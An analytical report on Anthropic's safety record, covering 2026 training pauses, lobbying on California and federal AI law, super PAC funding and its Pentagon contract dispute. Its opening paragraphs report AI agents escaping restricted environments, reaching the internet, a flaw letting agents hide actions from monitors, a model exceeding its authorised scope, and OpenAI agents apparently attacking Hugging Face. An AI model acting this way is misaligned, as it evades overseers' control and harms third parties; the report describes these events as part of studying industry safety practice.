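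OpenAI's September pause was shorter than its rival's in August but broader. It began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before resuming. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that it restarted RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

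OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October, so it was no quicker than Anthropic to tell the public. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, had published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they had not verified the fixes. Outsiders therefore have little basis for judging whether 11 days was long enough.

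The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI was also shelving a launch, the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI may have been thinking about lawsuits as much as safety, since another break-in by one of its models would have been very hard to defend. This is still the clearest case in 2026 of a failed safety test stopping a planned flagship, and it happened at Anthropic's main competitor.

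### Amodei's call to "pace the frontier"

Anthropic distinguishes pacing within a company, which means putting safety ahead of speed when they conflict, from pacing across the industry, which means agreeing on a process that stops competition from pushing everyone to cut corners. It had argued for industry-wide pacing in June, when The Irish Times (2026) reported its call for a coordinated and verifiable way to slow or temporarily pause development. It warned that a slowdown by one company alone could backfire, the same reason it had given for dropping its pause commitment in February.

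Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, developed this into a plan in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September. It has three steps:

1. Developers let outside evaluators work inside the company.
2. Companies coordinate on the pace of progress.
3. Governments and companies cooperate globally.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and pledged to match the commitment on embedded evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right", which does not commit xAI to anything. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

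The step Anthropic took alone concerns who can watch its work, not how fast it goes. It is still useful, because companies can't coordinate on pace unless someone can check that each is keeping to the agreement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, similarly calls for predictable, verifiable pacing instead of case-by-case decisions (Nolan, 2026). All the pauses in the table were case-by-case decisions, and the public learned of them from the companies.

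Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued for a less demanding view, in which pacing doesn't require a fixed delay, only that developers take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. By that test, a company could keep releasing models every ten weeks and still be pacing itself if its safety work was ready each time. The difficulty is that the company usually decides what counts as ready.

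Anthropic's own releases did not slow after the essay. The company launched Opus 5.5 ten days later, noting that this was its first release since the call for pacing and that METR and others had tested it beforehand. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, 69 days after Fable 5.1 and one day less than Anthropic's median gap. The Hungarian news site Infostart reports in *Még egy nagyot gurított az Anthropic a tőzsdei megmérettetése előtt* (2026) that Fable 5.2 was faster and 20 percent cheaper than its predecessor.

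Anthropic began presenting its shares to investors the day after that launch, according to its *Announcements*. A stock market listing gives a company an obvious reason to show its best product, but a 69-day gap was ordinary for Anthropic, so the listing may not have affected the date. In November, Scripps News reported a pause on general releases. The pause breaks this pattern but is too recent to affect the gaps in the release table.

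## Lobbying: from California's SB 1047 to the 2026 midterm elections

Amodei's plan for pacing the whole industry would need governments to take part. Anthropic spends more than OpenAI on lobbying the US government, but that spending alone isn't evidence of a safety mission, because a company can lobby to pass or block a strict law. Anthropic's requests are easier to judge because it made many of them in public letters.

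### How much the companies spend

Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report on federal disclosures. Infobae reports that Anthropic spent $2.11 million in the third quarter and OpenAI $1.53 million. Over the nine months, Anthropic spent $5.64 million, about 50% more than OpenAI's $3.75 million.

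Nvidia spent $6.04 million on lobbying over the same period. It uses the tax code's definition of lobbying, while Anthropic and OpenAI use the one in the lobbying law, so only Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures are directly comparable. All three spend modestly by Washington standards. Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, spent about $24 million in 2024.

The companies' disclosures list the subjects they lobbied on but give little indication of which side they took. Anthropic's list for the third quarter included a children's online safety bill, export controls, and a bill to make data-centre companies pay electricity costs that now fall on households. OpenAI's contacts with government covered cybersecurity tests of its most advanced models, safety oversight, and protection from antitrust law when competitors share information. Some of this lobbying is ordinary business. Federal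 rules on releasing new models also became a priority for the industry after the government halted Claude Fable 5 in June, and Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in those rules.

### SB 1047 and Anthropic's amendments

In 2024, Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, was trying to pass SB 1047, the first serious attempt by an American state to regulate frontier models. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have required their developers to write a plan for preventing catastrophes, defined as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance on these plans. The state could have sued a developer for an inadequate plan even if nobody had been harmed.

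Anthropic (2024) replied on 23 July with a letter headed "Support if Amended", which promised to support the bill only if legislators made every change it listed. The letter surprised many observers, according to the NZ Herald, because Anthropic was supposed to be the company that wanted regulation.

Anthropic's main objection was to the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. The company argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked. Its own leaders had spent months drafting the RSP, but applying it to a first product launch still uncovered many ambiguities. Anthropic argued that an agency with no experience building models might well require the wrong things.

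Anthropic wanted to rely on deterrence instead. Each developer would have to publish a plan but could decide what went into it. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model. This was a concession, since Anthropic sells such models and could be liable itself. Anthropic compared such misuse with a terrorist using a laptop to plan an attack. Courts don't blame the laptop's maker, which had no realistic way to prevent the attack, but a developer can train a model to refuse.

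Legislators amended the bill in August. The table lists Anthropic's main requests and their results, based mostly on Anthropic's own later account. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) also reports the changes to the new office and the perjury penalties.

| Anthropic's request in July | The bill in August |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, with some powers moved to an existing agency |
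| Limit action before any harm to missing plans, false statements and imminent catastrophes | Narrowed substantially, but the attorney general could still seek court orders |
| Make the quality of a plan count when courts decide liability | Included |
| Remove criminal penalties for perjury | Replaced with civil penalties |
| Drop identity checks on large buyers of cloud computing | Not addressed |
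| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident, not 72 hours | Not addressed |
| Narrow the protections for whistleblowers | Not addressed |

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original version and Anthropic's own proposal. It believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. Anthropic had not got all the amendments it wanted, so its July letter did not commit it to any support. The August letter therefore went further than Anthropic had promised, though it did not endorse the bill.

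OpenAI publicly opposed the bill the same day. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it supported the aim of safe development, but that rules for frontier models belonged at the federal level and SB 1047 could drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). That was a little unfair, since OpenAI did object to state agencies handling weapons risks, but its letter contains nothing comparable to Anthropic's seven pages of amendments.

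Google formally opposed the bill unless it was amended, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. In a letter quoted by Local News Matters, Google warned that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reports a letter in which Meta complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", meaning developers who let others download and modify their models. Anthropic was clearly the least hostile of the four. But a few days later Elon Musk, whose company xAI emphasizes safety much less, said publicly that California should probably pass the bill, a statement at least as supportive as anything Anthropic wrote.

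The bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed it in September.

### Did Anthropic weaken the bill or make it workable?

Critics in the AI safety community accuse Anthropic of weakening SB 1047 while keeping its reputation as a supporter of regulation. The weakening is hard to dispute, since Wiener revised the bill partly on Anthropic's advice, as Daily Sabah reports, and the revisions removed much of the state's power to act before a disaster. Some critics also claim, wrongly, that Anthropic opposed mandatory safety plans. In its July letter, Anthropic asked the state to require the plans and to penalise companies that misrepresented how well they followed them.

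Anthropic wanted companies to decide what their safety plans contained. Under that arrangement, a developer could have removed a pause commitment from its plan, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and the state could not have intervened unless a catastrophe was imminent.

Deterrence is also weakest against the largest disasters. A company that can pay at most $5 billion before going bankrupt has no more to lose from a $50 billion catastrophe than from a $5 billion one. Anthropic presented it as an advantage that people who doubted the risks could ignore them "at their own peril", but the harm would have fallen mostly on other people.

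Anthropic argues in its defence that the amendments made the bill workable and could broaden its support. The argument about workability is reasonable, given how often Anthropic has had to rewrite its own policy. The evidence that the amendments won support is weaker. OpenAI, Google and Meta still objected, and the state Senate had passed the stricter version nearly unopposed, according to The Nation (2024). But Newsom was the one who needed persuading, and since he vetoed the amended bill, it is hard to believe he would have signed a stricter one.

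The approach did better a year later with Wiener's next bill, SB 53, the California law on safety frameworks. The law also protected whistleblowers and required developers to report their most serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days, the period Anthropic had asked for in 2024. It did not include liability for catastrophes, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic had warned that with transparency alone, companies could adopt very weak practices and face only public disapproval.

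Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. It would have preferred federal rules but did not want to wait for Washington to agree on them. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI did not endorse the bill. Anthropic had not given SB 1047 such clear support in 2024, but SB 53 was a much milder law.

### State laws and federal preemption

The sharpest disagreement since then has been over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The table compares what Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for.

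| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Sought amendments, then thought the benefits likely outweighed the costs | Opposed |
| SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| State laws on frontier models | Supports California's and New York's | Wants federal rules instead |
| Federal preemption | Opposes it unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards | Prefers a single federal framework |
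| National rules (2026) | Government power to block dangerous releases | Mandatory safety rules |

In May 2025, Anthropic lobbied members of Congress to vote against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. The bill was part of the Trump administration's AI policy. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that White House officials complained at a meeting about the lobbying and the former Biden staff Anthropic had hired. Most technology companies were then trying to win the administration's favour. Albergotti doubted that the lobbying would change much, but thought it might help Anthropic recruit researchers who saw the company as principled.

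Irritating a government hurts a company more than spending money on lobbying does, especially if the company also wants government contracts. Anthropic took that risk to support a position that left it open to more regulation, which is some of the best evidence in its favour.

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, sponsored the state's RAISE Act. Before signing it in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to agree to weaker reporting requirements and smaller penalties, which brought it closer to California's law. Leading the Future, the industry-backed network that later spent millions to defeat Bores, supports this final version, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026).

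By July 2026, Anthropic was asking for much more than California or New York had enacted. It argued that transparency was no longer enough and that governments should verify companies' safety claims, impose civil penalties, and eventually be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe (Anthropic, 2026).

This would allow enforcement before harm occurs, which Anthropic had told California to avoid. The change is less opportunistic than it looks, because Anthropic had written in August 2024 that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once the industry knew more about what worked. It made the new proposal almost two years later. If Congress adopted it, the government could delay Anthropic's own flagship models, and lobbying would have affected the company's core strategy. But CNBC had reported that month that Congress was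 unlikely to pass any AI legislation in 2026, so the proposal carried little short-term risk for Anthropic.

Technology companies also fund trade associations that lobby for their members collectively, so a company can benefit from opposition to a bill without signing a letter itself. Transformer found in 2024 that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were all either lobbying against SB 1047 themselves or members of groups that were, though it cautioned that members don't necessarily share all of a group's positions. Trade associations also opposed California's SB 813, a law Newsom signed in 2026 that creates a voluntary system in which approved organisations assess AI models. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed several technology associations against the bill and AI safety groups in favour.

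### The midterm elections and whose money paid for them

Two networks of super PACs, Public First and Leading the Future, spent heavily on AI policy in the 2026 midterms. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Public First wants stricter regulation, while Leading the Future wants light federal rules. They agree on some things, such as protecting children online. Public First's co-founder Brad Carson also accepts that a comprehensive federal law could reasonably override state laws.

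The press usually called these the Anthropic network and the OpenAI network. NDTV Profit reported the results, using Public First's own figure for its total spending.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Candidates who won | 10 | 41, with two races still undecided |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

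The win rates are a poor guide to influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Some winners may also disappoint their backers. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then publicly supported state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose.

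Public First backed fewer winners, but some of them have a record on AI legislation. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, won seats in the House of Representatives with its help. The group's most expensive campaign was for Bores, who lost his Manhattan primary in June.

Anthropic paid for none of this directly. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, the non-profit at the head of the network. It barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections, but the press took the gift as support for candidates, as in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Neither organisation corrected the reports until a journalist at Transformer asked whether the gift complied with a ban on political contributions by government contractors (*Anthropic's donations can't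 be used to influence elections*). Anthropic may therefore have imposed the restriction more because of that law than because of any scruple about elections.

Transformer suggests the confusion helped Public First, because it looked like a match for its rival and could attract other donors. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, and this time said openly that neither gift could be used to elect anyone to federal, state or local office.

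Despite the restriction, Anthropic's money can allow Public First Action to spend more on elections. A non-profit of this kind generally has to keep election work below half of its spending, so if it spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections. The public education can also be close to campaigning. One advertisement said that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asked viewers to call him about AI safeguards.

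In May, Amodei also gave the Public First super PAC $1 million of his own money, which it could use in campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Public First Action, which campaigns for transparency from AI companies, does not disclose its donors, so most of the rest of the money cannot be traced.

On the other side, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife personally gave $25 million to Leading the Future. About $100 million more was tied to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI says it is independent of the group, but the newspaper adds that the company's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive the group.

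Anthropic gave $40 million of company money that could not be spent on elections, and its chief executive made a small personal donation that could. OpenAI's large donation came from its president, Brockman, and should not be treated as a company decision. It should not be ignored either, because Brockman helps run the company and stands to gain a great deal from its success.

Some employees opposed their leaders' political spending. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI's staff protested over the Bores race. A separate super PAC supporting Bores got most of its money from two safety employees, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. Carson told CNBC that Public First Action also had donors at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

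For Anthropic, the sums are small. Its $40 million is about 0.05 percent of what it raised from its share sale in November.

### Does regulation suit Anthropic?

Opponents of SB 1047 told Fortune (2024) that the bill could concentrate AI in the hands of a few rich companies. The general worry is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. A large company might support rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. On this view, Anthropic's support for regulation is a business strategy.

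The details of Anthropic's requests mostly don't fit a plan to crush small companies. It wanted to keep SB 1047's $100 million threshold and let a state agency raise it later. It also asked that the law cover a company adapting someone else's model only after the company had spent $10 million or 10 percent of the model's original cost, whichever was greater. For a model that cost $200 million, the threshold would be $20 million, which few start-ups could spend on one adaptation.

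A subtler version of the charge is that the bill would have given Anthropic an advantage over large rivals. Anthropic already had a safety framework in 2024, while Meta and xAI did not, so a law requiring one would have burdened those companies more. But OpenAI and Google also had frameworks, and they opposed the bill even though they stood to gain the same advantage. If this kind of self-interest explained Anthropic's position, one would expect OpenAI and Google to have shared it.

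Other requests are harder to separate from commercial interest. Anthropic asked California to drop SB 1047's rules on pricing for computing power and its identity checks for cloud customers. Two of Anthropic's investors, Amazon and Google, are among the largest sellers of cloud computing. Anthropic said that the pricing rules had nothing to do with catastrophes and that the identity checks duplicated federal requirements, and both reasons may be sound. In 2026, Anthropic called for action against "distillation attacks", in which a competitor trains a model on Claude's answers. It cites national security, but such action would also protect its product.

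Even a government power to block releases might suit Anthropic. After the June order against Fable 5, the company could reasonably prefer a law that sets out when the government may stop a model.

Anthropic says its proposals would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself, and most of them would. Self-interest explains its requests on cloud computing and distillation well enough, but it doesn't explain its fight with the White House over preemption nearly as well. A company that wanted only light, predictable regulation could have asked for one mild federal law to replace the state laws, as Leading the Future did. Reputation and recruitment probably account for some of Anthropic's choice, but these motives are not fully separate from the safety mission, because Anthropic's reputation rests on it.

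The gap between the two companies narrowed in September 2026. Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, about seven weeks after it discovered that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. This went further than its position in 2024, when it already wanted federal regulation but pointed to voluntary commitments and to bills that would fund research and support a federal testing institute. A national law could also give OpenAI the relief from state laws that it had long sought.

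On 29 September, leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI signed an accord at the White House with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. They agreed to internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It also doesn't give the government the power to block a dangerous model, a power Anthropic had been requesting two months earlier.

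## Military and state contracts: Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Four days before the White House signing, a federal appeals court ruled that the Pentagon could lawfully exclude Anthropic's models from its systems as a security risk. The dispute was over usage restrictions, the contract terms that bar a developer's customer from using a model in certain ways. Anthropic would not let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement.

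Choosing customers is part of a company's core strategy, so a refusal that lost Anthropic its place in the Pentagon is stronger evidence than a policy document that its safety mission changes its conduct. But Anthropic had also moved onto classified networks before its rivals, and US forces reportedly used Claude in operations in Venezuela and Iran.

### How the developers entered the market

Claude has been available on the US government's classified networks since June 2024. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic claims to have been the first frontier developer on them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) took effect the same month and covered everyone who used its products, but the company also began to grant exceptions to selected government agencies, for instance to let them analyse foreign intelligence.

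In November 2024, Anthropic partnered with Amazon's cloud business and Palantir, a data-analysis company with large defence contracts, to supply Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies. In June 2025, it introduced Claude Gov for national security customers, a set of models that refuse less often when they handle classified material. The next month, the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

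Three of Anthropic's rivals had once ruled out much of this work.

| Company | Earlier rule | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No "military and warfare" uses | OpenAI deleted the ban in January 2024 |
| Meta | No military uses of its Llama models | Meta made an exception for US agencies and their contractors in November 2024 |
| Google | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that breaks international norms | Google dropped the pledge in February 2025 |

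Anthropic was therefore no slower than its rivals to take on military work. OpenAI lifted its ban on military use five months before Claude reached the classified networks, but did not agree to put its models on them until February 2026. It explains in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it had not thought its safeguards were ready. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Judged by classified work alone, Anthropic would have ranked at the end of 2025 among the large developers most willing to do military work.

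Anthropic doesn't regard military work as a compromise of its mission. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company and the department share a commitment to American security and to the urgent use of AI across the government. On that view, a military contract can't by itself show that the mission has failed. A better test of the mission is what Anthropic will refuse to do for a military customer.

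### The demand for "all lawful purposes"

*Anthropic refuses Pentagon's new terms* (Field, 2026) reports that in early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to renegotiate the military's contracts with all the AI developers. The Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic accepted every lawful national security use except the two it had ruled out.

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two refusals. It argued that today's frontier models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger American troops and civilians. This is a safety argument in the ordinary sense, and it would no longer apply if models became reliable enough. Anthropic called mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, an objection that would remain even if models improved.

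The Pentagon's case was about who should decide how the military uses Claude. An official told reporters that the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" (quoted in Thubron, *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label*). The argument has some merit, because voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and a commander who relies on Claude in a crisis needs to know that it won't refuse. But suppliers often decline to sell, and the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else.

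A requirement that surveillance be lawful is also a weaker limit than it sounds. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency bought data on Americans' movements without a warrant, with its lawyers' approval. A powerful model could search and combine such data on a scale no team of analysts could manage.

Anthropic rejected the new terms on 26 February, less than 24 hours before the Pentagon's deadline. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology and gave those already using it six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026) quotes his warning that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The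 government usually reserves this label for companies from unfriendly countries, such as China's Huawei.

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours. It said that it opposed the designation, had asked the government to offer all developers the same terms, and wanted the dispute with Anthropic resolved. OpenAI may have been sincere, but by signing, it gave the Pentagon a replacement just when Anthropic's refusal might have caused the most difficulty.

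The designation was narrower than Hegseth's threat. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March, and Amodei said it affected only customers who used Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Some contractors, including Lockheed Martin, were already distancing themselves from the company, according to Gamereactor's *Pentagon officially labels Anthropic a supply chain risk "effective immediately"*.

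The Pentagon objected to the model itself as well as the wording of the contract. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, complained to CNBC of policy preferences "baked into the model through its constitution", the document that describes the values Anthropic trains Claude to have. He argued that these preferences could leave soldiers with ineffective weapons and protection, according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*.

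Anthropic still wanted the military as a customer. Amodei apologised for the tone of an internal post that had leaked to the press, and offered the military Anthropic's models at nominal cost, with support from the company's engineers, for as long as the transition took.

### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

Neither company has published its full contract. OpenAI has released excerpts, and after criticism it expanded them on 2 March. Anthropic has described its two exceptions.

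| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | All lawful national security uses, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes", consistent with law, operational requirements and safety protocols |
| Autonomous weapons | No use in fully autonomous weapons | No independent control of autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data, "consistent with applicable laws" |
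| Other high-stakes decisions | No separate exception | No automated decisions where the same rules require a person's approval |
| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | No exclusion announced | A new agreement needed, according to OpenAI |
| Technical controls | Limits built into Claude | Cloud use only, with OpenAI's own filters and security-cleared staff |

Anthropic's exceptions apply even to uses the law permits, while OpenAI's mostly follow the law. Suppose the Pentagon lawfully bought the location records of a million Americans and asked a model to profile each of them. Anthropic's exception would rule this out. OpenAI's original text prohibited only "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, so it might have allowed the request. The March additions cover deliberate tracking through purchased data, which removes much of the difference between the written terms.

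Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and special reviews for some autonomous weapons, but doesn't ban them. A contract clause that applies only where the rules require human control may therefore add little to those rules. OpenAI relies more on its technical controls. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would have to run the model on the weapon itself, and its agreement allows only cloud use. That would prevent a drone from carrying the model, but may not prevent a model in a data centre from sending targets to a drone.

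OpenAI also says that later changes in the law can't loosen its terms, because the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today. In the published excerpts, only the Pentagon's weapons directive has a date that ties it to a particular version.

Critics interviewed by The Intercept were unconvinced. A former Pentagon official called the qualification about "intentional" surveillance a loophole, since an agency can collect Americans' data while looking for something else. Brad Carson, a former Army general counsel, doubted that the Pentagon would even count building dossiers from government and commercial databases as surveillance. Carson is not neutral, since he co-founded Public First, which Anthropic helps to fund. Alan Rozenshtein, a former lawyer in the Justice Department's national security division, said OpenAI could settle the matter only by releasing the contract. OpenAI's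 head of national security replied to one request for the contract's language that she had no obligation to share it.

OpenAI replies, fairly, that a written restriction means little if the developer can't detect violations. It says its filters and staff can check that the Pentagon keeps to the terms, and criticises other developers for weakening their models' safeguards and relying on usage policies. Anthropic did make Claude Gov refuse less. But the appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, so Anthropic was not relying on the contract alone.

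OpenAI says it shares both of Anthropic's red lines, and it adds a third. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic gave up the Pentagon's business when it could not get wording it trusted.

### The lawsuits and the position in November

The Pentagon had relied on two laws to exclude Anthropic, and on 9 March the company challenged it in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures later that month and struck them down permanently on 27 August. The National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) sets out her three grounds, each sufficient on its own:

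- The government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment.
- It had in effect banned the company permanently without notice or a hearing.
- Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the supply chain law and acted arbitrarily.

Lin found that the whole justification rested on a four-page memo by Michael, written after two of the three measures Anthropic was challenging. The memo assumed that Anthropic could still access its models after the military had installed them, a claim the government later dropped. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports two further contradictions that Lin identified. Days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its technology, which would have treated the company as essential. The government was also still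 discussing sensitive uses of Claude Mythos with the company.

Anthropic lost its argument that the measures violated the separation of powers, and its claims against agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. Lin did not order anyone to buy Claude, and she accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers.

The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September when it reviewed the Pentagon's other designation, made under a 2018 law on supply chain security. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a security risk of the kind the law covers. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports the majority's view that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it saw as essential, not because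 Anthropic favoured regulation. The majority also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond.

The two rulings concern different designations, but the judges also saw the government's motives differently. Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic's restrictions were wise. The Washington majority said the president and the secretary must balance the competing risks. That supports the Pentagon's right to exclude Claude but does not show that Anthropic was wrong to refuse.

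The majority opinion describes blocked requests to Claude, which is awkward for Anthropic because the company had said in February that, to its knowledge, its exceptions had not affected a single government mission. The blocks may have come from other limits built into Claude, so both accounts can be true. Still, the blocked requests suggest that military users ran into more restrictions than the phrase "two narrow exceptions" implies.

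After the September ruling, Anthropic said it was considering further review. On 20 November, the day after its shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. He said the Pentagon was not using Claude for war or supply chain activities, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### Civilian agencies and foreign governments

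Trump's February order applied well beyond the military, and civilian agencies soon began to stop using Claude, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. After Lin's judgment, the order is no longer a reason for agencies to avoid Claude, but any agency can still choose another supplier.

Before the dispute, Anthropic sought government business much as its rivals did. In August 2025, it and OpenAI each offered federal agencies their models for $1. That month, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* kept existing limits on surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring by law enforcement. The objection to domestic surveillance therefore predates the Pentagon's ultimatum, which makes it harder to dismiss as a publicity gesture.

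Anthropic has also kept looking for civilian government work since the dispute. It has committed $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up scientific research with AI.

Evidence from outside the United States is more limited and shows little difference between the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed agreements with the British government in 2025 to explore uses of AI in public services. Neither agreement tested a restriction the way the Pentagon's demand did.

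### What the refusal cost

The contract at the centre of the dispute was worth up to $200 million, according to *US judge rules Trump administration’s blacklisting of Anthropic illegal* (Dayanc, 2026). Anthropic warned in court filings that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions. In its prospectus, it tells investors that the government's actions may cause "material revenue losses", but also that government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*.

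That percentage could understate the loss because it leaves out contracts Anthropic would have won without the dispute, or overstate it because the $200 million was a ceiling and not a guaranteed payment. A direct loss in the hundreds of millions of dollars would be roughly 1 percent of the $33.1 billion in revenue Anthropic took in over the first nine months of 2026.

Quarterly figures in Asianet Newsable's *Will OpenAI Go Public?* show how quickly the $200 million contract shrank relative to Anthropic's revenue. In the first quarter, when Anthropic refused, revenue was $4.7 billion, so the contract equaled almost four days of sales. By the third quarter, revenue had reached $16.8 billion, and the contract equaled little more than one day of sales.

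The refusal must have looked riskier in February than it does now, given these figures. If Hegseth had been able to enforce his threat, no company with military business could have dealt with Anthropic. That would have included Amazon and Google, which invest in Anthropic and supply it with computing power, and losing them could have crippled the company. Anthropic replied the same day, saying that Hegseth lacked the authority and that no punishment would change its position. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all said they would keep offering Claude to customers outside Pentagon work, so Anthropic was right about the practical effect, but it could not have been sure of that when it refused.

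Anthropic also gained from the dispute. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US app chart, and some ChatGPT users switched to it after OpenAI's deal. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that the number of customers paying more than $100,000 a year has grown more than twelvefold, from 950. Most of that growth probably has little to do with the Pentagon, because Anthropic's business depends heavily on coding tools. Still, it suggests that the dispute did not seriously damage the company's reputation among businesses.

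Anthropic had no guarantee that defying the administration would earn it goodwill, and the administration could hurt it in other ways, as the forced suspension of Fable 5 in June demonstrated. A sceptic could say that Anthropic traded a small customer for a great deal of goodwill, but that describes the outcome better than the decision. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists the Pentagon among the risks that the company disclosed to investors eight months later.

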